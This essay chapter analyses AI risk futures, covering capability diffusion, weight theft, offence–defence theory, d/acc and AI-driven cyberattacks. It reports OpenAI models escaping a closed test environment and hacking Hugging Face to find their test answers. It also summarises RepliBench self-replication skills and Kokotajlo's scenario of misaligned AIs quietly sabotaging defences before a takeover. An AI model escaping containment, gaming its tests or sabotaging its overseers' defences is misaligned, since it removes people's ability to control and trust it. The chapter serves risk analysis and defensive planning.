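Falling training costs are a problem even for a treaty that nobody breaks. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to build a system of any given ability. The performance effect is that everyone can build a better system for the same money, so the biggest spenders tend to stay ahead.

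The access effect is fast, and the Bristol team's AGIs would not stay expensive for long. Suppose a system that can design a plague costs $1 billion to train, and that the cost falls threefold every year. It drops to $10 million in a little over four years, which many companies and universities could afford, to $100,000 in under nine years, and to $1,000 in less than 13.

Threefold is close to the measured rate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, not counting cheaper chips. Their uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, which means the fall from $1 billion to $1,000 would take between about 8 and 23 years. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, but it would have to slow a great deal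 for scarcity to last a century.

The performance effect is some comfort, because the leaders would have better AI to defend everyone else with. But their lead is currently short. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights were about three months behind the best models overall. The critic of AI 2040 puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months. A lead, however long, helps only if better AI can stop the attack.

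A cap on capability gives researchers time to make AI safe, but it also lets outsiders catch up. From 2035 to 2040 the supervised AIs in the scenario stay at roughly the same level, while cheaper computing brings that level within reach of more people. Alexander acknowledges that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, a deal that doesn't rely on trust becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. He thinks cheap measures could slow this spread, but that stopping it might require authoritarian ones.

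The most obvious way to cheat is a secret state project. One analysis imagines such a project under a Chinese hydroelectric power station, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million. It estimates that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That estimate depends on the Consortium withholding new algorithms. Within six years, if algorithms keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, a hidden project with one four-hundredth of the world's chips could train what all of those chips could have trained at the start. Publishing research would help such a project. The plan's designers estimate that under total transparency, about two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects. They accept this because they are more afraid of bad regulation, for which they think public scrutiny is the best remedy.

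Some people think a small secret project could succeed quickly. Kokotajlo replies that if it could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects, with vastly more chips, could do so in a few months, and today's race would be even more dangerous than he thinks. This is a good reason to prefer his plan to a race, but it doesn't show that the secret project would take longer than two years.

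### Theft, imitation and escape

An outsider who can steal a dangerous model doesn't have to train one. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, set out five levels of security against such theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Level 1 keeps out amateurs, level 3 should withstand criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and level 5 should withstand the most capable states even when the theft is among their top priorities. RAND judged that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from governments.

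In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its protection of model weights to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not states that targeted the company specifically. AI 2040 calls for weights that even a hostile state can't steal, and says this will probably be essential once AI matches top human experts. It says protecting algorithms to the same standard would be extremely difficult, since researchers can carry ideas out in their heads.

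The risk of theft depends on how many holders there are as well as how good their security is. If each has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft is 14 per cent with three holders and 79 per cent with thirty. AI 2040 proposes spreading the technology to dozens of companies so that none can dominate. This would give thieves more targets unless the companies share a few very secure sites, as the plan also proposes.

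Distillation lets a developer copy part of a stronger model's ability without stealing the model, by training another model on its answers. The stronger model's owner can limit how many questions each customer asks and look for suspicious patterns, but blocking all questions would make the model useless. Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project now sees distillation as a reason to begin with American regulation, since slower progress in the United States would leave Chinese developers with less to copy. Under AI 2040, an imitator would also need enough chips for training, and most chips would be under inspection.

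The model itself might also break out. Fortune (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, had escaped from a closed test environment that July. According to 80,000 Hours, a model exploited previously unknown software flaws to get out, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. Although escape was only a means of finding those answers, the containment still failed, and AI 2040 relies on similar containment for years.

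To survive after escaping, a rogue AI would also have to copy its weights, obtain computers and keep the copies running. The UK AI Security Institute measured such skills separately in *RepliBench* (2025). The best model it tested, given ten attempts at each task, succeeded at least half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but struggled to pass identity checks when renting computers and to set up copies that would last. Models have become much more capable since those results from early 2025.

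Tracking chips helps most with finding an escaped model, because the model needs hardware to run on. As long as the strongest models require a large data centre, inspectors have a fairly short list of places to search. Falling costs will let more people train a dangerous model and will also lengthen that list, until it includes machines that nobody thought to register.

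## The claim that defence will beat attack

In some depictions, everyone has powerful AI and nobody is monitored, because defences are good enough to make attacks fail. This would avoid the risk of tyranny that comes with surveillance, and it wouldn't depend on keeping AI expensive or secret. But it works only if defenders can win and their defences are ready before the first serious attack.

The offence–defence balance is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. Defensive dominance means that protection is cheaper or more effective than attack. Depictions of this kind show AI leading to defensive dominance, and one piece of theory gives that idea some support.

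### When both sides spend more

Scholars of war often express the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio. On this view, if an invader needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, it needs $6 million to overcome $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border does little good, because the enemy can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. France ended its Maginot Line before the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both sides had had twice the resources, the defenders might have done notably better.

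Garfinkel and Dafoe work through a similar example with software. Attackers look for flaws that the software's owners don't know about, and the owners look for the same flaws in order to fix them. Suppose that a program has ten flaws and each side finds *x* of them, independently and at random. On average, the owners will have missed (10 − *x*)/10 of the attacker's finds, so the attacker can expect to hold this many usable flaws:

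*x* × (10 − *x*)/10

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker expects | Chance of holding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

Better tools on both sides help the attacker until each side finds five flaws, and help the owners after that. When each side has found only a few flaws, they are rarely the same ones. Once the owners have found nearly all the flaws, the attacker has few left to use. AI makes flaws much easier for everyone to find, so it could push software towards the bottom of the table. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may also find the same flaws, which would help the owners.

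Garfinkel and Dafoe measure the attacker's success by the average number of usable flaws. For a catastrophe, the attacker's chance of having at least one (the last column) matters more, because one may be enough. In this example, that chance stays at 90 per cent or higher until the owners have found all ten flaws, and then it drops to zero. Defence still wins in the end, but it doesn't help much until it is almost complete.

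Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce this rise and fall:

1. An attack fails at any point that the defender has fully protected.
2. With enough spending, the defender can fully protect every point.
3. With less spending than that, the defender leaves gaps that an attacker can exploit.
4. The attack as a whole succeeds if it gets through somewhere and fails if it gets through nowhere.

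A ship defending itself against missiles probably can't meet the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and they get in each other's way if the ship fires too many at once. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile. On average, one missile gets through if the attacker fires ten missiles at a ship with ten interceptors, and a hundred get through if each side fires a thousand. So the attacker benefits when both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover around a target and take on several attackers in turn.

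They leave pathogens to future work, although pathogens are the threat for which hopeful depictions most need an answer. A rich world could give everybody a perfect vaccine against one disease, but an attacker can design another pathogen, and then the defender has to start again. Filtering the air works against any airborne germ, so it comes closer to covering every point of attack, until someone makes a pathogen that spreads another way.

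New attacks are a problem for the theory in general. The software example assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. They also point out that technology can introduce new forms of conflict, as well as more of the existing ones. If superintelligence keeps inventing weapons, each new one may start near the top of the table, where more effort on both sides helps attackers. The world could then always be in danger from the newest weapon, even if defence eventually beats each one.

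### From active shields to defensive acceleration

Optimistic depictions relied on superior defence long before today's AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined molecular machines that copy themselves, and warned that careless or hostile people might release some that spread like a plague. He proposed an "active shield", an automatic defence made of other tiny machines that would fight the dangerous ones roughly as white blood cells fight bacteria, and would be designed to limit its use as a weapon. He hoped that whoever led in the technology would use the lead to build shields before anyone else could build the threat.

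Bill Joy objected in 2000 that a shield might attack the living world, as an immune system attacks the body in an autoimmune disease. Anyone who could build a shield would also know a lot about building the machines it was meant to stop. Because dangerous machines could appear anywhere, the shield would also have to be everywhere and under somebody's control, like Bostrom's panopticon.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants defences that no central authority has to run. In a late 2023 essay he called his approach d/acc, in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He would speed up protection against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation, and let more dangerous technologies develop more slowly. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that mountains had helped Switzerland keep its liberal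 government through the Second World War. He wants technology to make the rest of the world more like mountains and less like the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered.

Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) includes a scene set in 2042, when a new virus may be about to reach the reader's city. Monitoring wastewater and social media has helped to stop two earlier outbreaks. The virus's genetic sequence was published yesterday, and pocket air testers can already detect the virus. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing, because filters and ventilation already protect them. Later, about 60 per cent wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. After two months the disease, which might have been five times worse than Covid, has disappeared.

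Buterin's answer is much better than silence because he names a threat, says what stops it and has the filters installed before the virus arrives. That order is essential, since 60 per cent cooperation is enough only because filtered air has already slowed the spread. He doesn't say whether someone released the virus on purpose. An attacker who had read about the testers and filters might choose a pathogen they handle badly, or release several at once.

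He also doesn't say who paid for all this, though elsewhere in the essay he admits that open, decentralised technology is hard to make profitable. He proposes new ways for communities to fund it, with juries comparing pairs of projects and AI extending their judgements to the rest.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, produced a longer depiction. Its *Two new AI futures mapped out* introduced a d/acc pathway to 2035, presented as plausible but not as a prediction or an endorsement. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing Buterin and a dozen others. In it, neighbourhoods have solar panels and batteries that keep working when the main grid fails, and local container farms guarantee a minimum of food.

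The pathway explains well who would pay for the batteries. In normal times, their owners earn money by selling services to the grid, so nobody has to finance them purely as insurance. A commenter on the launch post questioned the costs, since batteries that can supply power for days are still very expensive and growing food under artificial light takes a lot of energy. Air filters and vaccine factories would be harder to fund this way, because they have fewer paying customers when there is no epidemic.

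Petrini and Erkers also expect rich communities to afford robust backup while poorer ones stay vulnerable. This is unfair when the electricity fails, but the damage stays mostly local. A pathogen, however, would keep circulating in the unprotected places and could mutate there.

### The argument over *AI 2027*

In one ending of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and several others, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with engineered pathogens in mid-2030. Buterin, in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), pointed out that the same world has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He found it inconsistent that the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install some sensors, lamps and filters.

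As an illustration, he suggests that better air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediately telling people they are infected by another factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. In the 2024 interview he had imagined a super-plague in which each case infects 18 others. The three measures would reduce that to exactly one, the threshold below which an outbreak dies out. That leaves no margin for broken filters or people who ignore the advice, though he thinks much larger reductions are possible.

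Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous even with his proposed defences, which don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones. But an AI already in a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. His argument holds only if the AI doesn't control all the local security forces, can't hack every country's defences at once, and doesn't dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare.

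Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that the same AIs would develop both the cures and the defences. He imagined that by 2028 the leading AI companies would have absorbed, partnered with or crushed their competitors, so misaligned AIs would develop nearly all new technology. These AIs could run many impressive defensive projects but leave out the ones that would stop them. For example, France might protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to an army of robots. Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with a safe AI could foil any particular attack, but he doubted that such a rival would exist and thought it probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead.

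The researcher Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He thought six months mattered less, because building things in the physical world takes years. He also suggested that the company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare them with a list from human experts. If the AI had missed a great idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo answered that people would not agree on what an omission meant. He said OpenAI could do far more to prevent dangerous concentrations of power, but few people take its failure to do so as proof of bad intentions.

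Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree somewhat about strategy. Buterin would rather protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than stop every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves"). Kokotajlo would prefer that too where feasible, but he notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't keep everyone in body armour. Both think that more time would help defenders and that building a single dominant AI shouldn't be the only plan.

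Kokotajlo then challenged Buterin to describe his scenario in three to five pages: one on what people could start building now, one on where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and the rest on how the misaligned AIs fail to take over, up to about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the protective tools, because nobody would be able to build them until 2028, and by then the dangerous AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. He added that he hoped he was wrong.

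I would score this exchange differently for different worlds.

 

Buterin shows that *AI 2027* needs to explain why everyone else's defences stayed weak, and Kokotajlo gives a plausible explanation. But Buterin doesn't show that anybody in that world would build the defences he describes.

Kokotajlo's explanation depends on the leading AI being misaligned. If it is safe, as hopeful depictions assume, most of his objection no longer applies, because the strongest AI would be working for the defenders and a six-month lead would help them instead. Buterin's argument therefore fits residual risk better than the scenario he was criticising, though protection would still have to reach people in time.

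### Whether one strong defence makes up for a weak one

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI often favours attackers. A pathogen can spread faster than anyone can make and distribute a treatment. Operators of power grids and water systems may take months or years to fix known software flaws, because they can't easily interrupt the service. The computer scientist Wei Dai made a more general objection to Buterin's 2023 essay. He argued that AI will probably speed up research in every direction, and that an advantage for attackers in just one of them could be enough to cause extinction. 80,000 Hours put this objection to Buterin in the interview.

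Buterin answered that strong defence in some domains can compensate for weak defence in others. He said that cannons made castles useless, but that it isn't clear physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

Whether this works depends on how many defences an attacker has to get past. Suppose there are five domains, and defence has a 95 per cent chance of holding in each, independently of the others. If a failure in any one of them is catastrophic, the chance that all five hold is

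0.95^5 ≈ 0.77,

which leaves a 23 per cent chance of catastrophe. To get the overall chance of safety up to 95 per cent, each domain would need about 99 per cent. But if an attacker had to break through all five, the chance of catastrophe would be only 0.05^5, or about one in three million.

Medieval warfare came closer to having several layers of defence. An army that had knocked down a castle still had to beat the defenders in the field, feed itself and hold the territory. Excellent cybersecurity, by contrast, doesn't protect someone exposed to a plague. It does help against an AI that would have to hack a laboratory to make one, and Buterin is right that fixing cybersecurity would block every takeover that depends on hacking, but it wouldn't stop a person with a downloaded model and their own laboratory from making one.

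Real defences are also unlikely to be independent. If the same AI designed all five, they might share a weakness and fail together. In the extreme case, where they always hold or fail together, the chance that all five hold rises from 77 to 95 per cent, but the chance that an attacker breaks through all five rises from one in three million to one in twenty.

Strong protection in one place can make an attack somewhere else more likely. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* describes an imaginary country that has stockpiled contagious weapons but won't use them on its neighbour, for fear that the disease will spread back across the border. The neighbour then builds impenetrable walls to keep out armies. The walls would also keep the disease in, so the first country could use its weapons more safely.

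Vaccines could have a similar effect. One reason for a government not to release a plague is that its own citizens might die, but secretly vaccinating them first would remove that reason. Open-source vaccines of the kind Buterin wants would reduce this danger if other countries could produce them quickly enough.

Partial progress towards defence may also be worse than none. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, the states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then need costly armies to deter each other. A world moving from a large attack advantage to a large defence advantage might have to pass through this worst case. The result concerns rival states, though, and is weak evidence about terrorists.

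### Getting defences in place

Buterin's own examples show that people can know how to build a defence and still not pay to put it everywhere. In 2024 he said that many useful protections against disease would need no coercion and perhaps $5 billion of government money at most, but weren't happening. Experts agreed that rooms should have filters or ultraviolet lamps, but he saw little effort to install them. Work on vaccines had stalled once the public stopped thinking about Covid. A lack of intelligence didn't cause these failures, so a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily fix them.

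In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. He thought that if defensive AI naturally stayed ahead of harmful AI, such a tool should have existed before the problem did. One missing product is weak evidence, but a similar delay would matter in a pandemic.

Faster research can leave too little time to build defences. Suppose a pathogen that could kill billions is ten years of research away, and fitting the world's buildings with good filters takes five years. If people start now, they finish five years before the pathogen can be made. If AI does the ten years of research in one but installation still takes five, they finish four years after it can be made. Robots could speed up installation too, as Buterin expects, but in this example they would have to make it at least five times faster.

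Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that when its journalists privately ask AI leaders what they fear most, almost all name a pathogen that spreads too quickly and quietly to stop. They think AI could help someone make one before governments and industry have perfected detection and prevention. Axios called this plausible but not likely.

Buterin considers the shortage of time the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay. In *d/acc* he proposes two ways to gain more time. The first is legal liability, which would extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm and so give them a reason to secure it. The second is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation each week, and the authorisation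 would cover either every chip or none.

He calls both measures temporary because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to match any given supercomputer five years later. A year or two might be enough to install filters if governments treated the work as a wartime emergency. But during that time, defences meant to work without a central authority would depend on three bodies, and any one of them could switch off most of the world's AI by refusing to sign.

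## Cyberattack and software defence

Most depictions of a safe future depend on software that attackers can't break into. In Buterin's scene from 2042, people put on masks when their pocket air testers beep, so someone who hacked the testers could keep them silent while a virus spread. The sealed data centres of *AI 2040* and the cameras of Bostrom's panopticon run on software too. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that cyberattacks can in principle lead to disasters in almost every other field.

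Amodei and Barak are fairly hopeful about cyber defence, but Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, found the matter less clear. He collected nine arguments that computer networks favour attackers and nine that they favour defenders, considered how AI would change each one, and concluded there is no single answer. Defenders design the network and can watch everything that happens on it, for example, but attackers choose when to strike and need to succeed only once.

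### From flaw to repair

All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider take control. Removing such a flaw takes four steps:

1. Somebody finds the flaw.
2. A programmer writes a fix.
3. The software's maker distributes the fix.
4. Everyone who uses the software installs it.

AI speeds up the first two steps most, because they consist of reading, writing and testing code. The last two depend more on other people. A hospital, for example, has to find out which machines run the faulty program, check that the fix won't break anything else, and choose when to switch the machines off.

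Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. If attackers need 30 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, a firm that installs every fix after two weeks is safe from that attack. If AI lets them do it in one day, the same firm is exposed for 13 days.

Defenders could also let AI install the fixes, but they have less room for error. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If a hospital's AI crashes a machine, a patient may die, while an attacker whose AI does the same has only wasted one attempt.

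### The Zero Energy test

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

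AISI had planted a weak path for the models to find in its earlier networks, but not in Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing this network. Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no login for the company's systems. AISI told it only that it had to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research division.

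| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Several conditions favoured the attacker, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*:

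- The models' safeguards against hacking were off.
- Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was responding to intruders.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly inside the simulation.
- The machines' security fixes dated from before September 2026.
- A misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

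The lack of human defenders in the test probably matters most. In a typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra, a security team would have had about 15 hours to notice the intruder. The mistake with the router is harder to judge. It gave the models a better start than AISI intended, but real networks contain such mistakes too, and specialists made this one in a network they had spent five months securing. Zero Energy also had none of the forgotten old machines or gullible staff that make real companies easier to attack. But the test didn't include cloud services, which most companies rely on.

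AI does less well against some real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 per cent with Sol to 63 per cent with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category. That limit may not last long, since AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, newer models have since improved faster than projected.

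Safeguards don't last on models that anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts these models about four months behind the leading ones. AISI regards that gap as the time defenders have to prepare. If the gap stayed the same, anyone could download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills by the spring of 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't show whether downloadable models will match the large jumps the leading models have made since February 2026.

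### More flaws found than fixed

Security researchers give each publicly known flaw a number in a shared catalogue. By 13 November, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), while another count was 97,664 the next morning. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) records that as late as the middle of the year, forecasters expected about 66,000 for 2026. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks most of the new entries come from searches with AI.

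Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of the year, or 1.4 per cent of the new entries, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI tools.

This is only partly reassuring, because the total number of flaws has doubled. At 1.4 per cent, attackers would use about 1,400 of this year's flaws, compared with fewer than 700 if the same share had applied to last year's. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that the number of exploitations grew by almost 100 per cent. Neither the share nor the number of exploited flaws measures how much damage attackers do, since they can use one flaw against thousands of victims.

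Attackers can also succeed without finding new flaws. In early November, British officials had still not seen exploitation rise along with discoveries of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The weaknesses involved were all old, and attackers were using cheap AI to exploit them faster and more persistently.

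The clearest evidence of a bottleneck after discovery comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. Partner organisations use its Mythos model to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic also reports some findings to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and keeps a public ledger of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

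| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the AI found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside reviewers checked | 6,376 |
| Findings that they confirmed | 6,009 |
| Ledger entries with the status "disclosed" | 5,087 |
| Ledger entries with the status "fixed" | 217 |

There were about four fixes for every hundred disclosures. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had listed nearly 12,000 more findings since September but only 15 more fixes. It also says maintainers have to check the findings of Anthropic's scanner themselves. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

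Nobody had yet checked most of the 37,966 findings, so comparing the 217 fixes with that total would be unfair. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix flaws in their own products, so those repairs never appear in the ledger. By the end of November, Anthropic was reporting 629 confirmed fixes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is still only about one fix for every eight disclosures, and a fix in the original code still has to reach everyone who runs a copy.

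Anthropic used to give maintainers 90 days before it published the details of a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. A short deadline makes sense if attackers with similar AI would soon find the same flaw. But it leaves maintainers as little as a third of the time to fix each flaw, when they already have thousands of reports to get through.

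### Organisations with old systems and few staff

Large technology companies can probably cope with this pace. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, are more worried about "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have too few security staff and install fixes slowly. A British government survey they cite found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and only 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

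Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect has been fairly rational. There are many more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, and the attackers choose the most profitable targets. A company also bears only part of the cost of a break-in, since it rarely has to compensate customers for leaked data. Companies therefore tend to start spending on security after an attack.

AI changes this calculation by making each attack cheaper. If breaking into a small clinic took $20,000 of skilled labour and earned a criminal $2,000 on average, nobody would do it for profit. If AI could do it for $168, the median cost of a run against Zero Energy, the criminal would earn almost 12 times the outlay. The real cost would be higher, because criminals also have to collect the money and avoid arrest, but the attack would still be profitable at any total cost below $2,000.

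Better-run organisations would suffer too, because they depend on weaker ones. If a hospital has 20 essential suppliers, and each has a 2 per cent chance of a crippling attack in a given year, the chance that at least one supplier goes down is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33.

The hospital could have perfect software of its own and still lose an essential supplier about once every three years.

Outside help can make up for some of the missing staff. The security company Wiz has invited infrastructure operators to apply for free AI scanning (Geller, 2026, *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities*). This gives a water company a useful list of its security flaws, but someone still has to repair them without cutting off the water.

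### The case for defenders

Defenders have one great advantage because they can search their code before anyone else sees it. Murphy and Stone mention that Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a very common database program, and got it fixed before release, so attackers never had a chance to use it. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief, Richard Horne, as saying that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand fixes in October.

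On this view, the many software flaws found in 2026 are mostly a backlog, and software owners will gain the advantage over attackers once they have fixed nearly all of them, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If AI also checks every new line of code before release, few new flaws will replace the old ones. Software could then stay secure after a few bad years.

Installation can be fast as well. Phones and web browsers already update themselves, and when a cloud company patches its servers, all its customers benefit at once. Small organisations could stop running their own systems and rent them from companies that run them well. AI could also rewrite old programs in newer programming languages that prevent some common kinds of mistake.

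The most ambitious form of defence is formal verification. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the program always does it, and a computer checks the proof. Testing can't give the same assurance, because it covers only some of the possible inputs. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years.

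A proof also doesn't weaken as attackers become more intelligent. If a program can't reveal a password to someone without permission, even a superintelligence can't find an input that makes it do so. A proof can show that no flaws of a given kind are left, which searching for them one at a time can't do.

The main obstacle to verifying software has been labour. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. Linux has around 40 million lines, which would take about 90,000 person-years at the same rate. AI can now write long proofs that a computer checks, so the labour required could fall enormously. But most of the fixes counted in 2026 repair individual flaws in ordinary code rather than prove that whole programs are secure. Murphy and Stone accept that verifying all software may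 become realistic for some well-equipped companies, but they doubt that it will help the others soon.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. Suppose an engineer specifies that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order, but forgets to require that the list contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this specification. Security is harder to specify than sorting, since someone has to think of everything the program must never reveal or allow. AI could suggest missing requirements, but people would still have to decide what they want.

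The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described. In 2018, researchers announced the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which let attackers read secret data, even from programs free of mistakes, by exploiting the way processors work ahead to save time.

Attackers can also get in through people. A verified login program will admit anyone who has the right password, including someone who stole it. In the summer of 2026, models from several AI companies reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Verified software wouldn't have stopped a model that had a valid password. It also wouldn't stop a dishonest employee, and it would correct a badly configured router only if the proof covered the settings.

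Verified programs don't protect anyone until they replace the old ones. A superintelligence might rewrite and verify the world's software in a week, but a factory would still have to stop production to install the new versions, and some old devices can't accept new software. Verification could therefore make the first two steps almost perfect without speeding up the fourth.

### What a secure world would contain

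A depiction in which cyber defence works has to explain how fixes reach everyone, including clinics with no security staff. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. Most small organisations would need someone else to do this for them. The depicted world therefore needs automatic updates or shared services, money to replace equipment that can't be updated, and probably laws that make owners pay for the harm their neglect causes others.

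Automatic updates are also a danger, because whoever controls them can reach every machine at once. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved. Sending updates to a few machines first would catch some of these problems, but would leave the rest exposed for longer to the flaws that the updates fix.

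Defenders also need access to the strongest models before attackers get them, and enough time to act on what they find. Four months may be plenty for Google, but it is very little time for a water company that updates its pumps once a year.

Most cyber defence doesn't have to be perfect. A society can usually recover from a hacked bank or even a hacked power grid, if it has backups and people who know how to run things by hand. But for a few systems, a single failure could be irreversible. These include nuclear command systems, machines that could make the DNA of a pathogen, and data centres that hold dangerous model weights. There are few enough of them that a rich world could verify their software, keep them off the internet and guard the people who work with them.

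For everything else, recovery matters as much as prevention. The home batteries in the Foresight Institute's pathway would be as useful after a cyberattack on the grid as after a storm, as long as they didn't all depend on a single app that could also be hacked.

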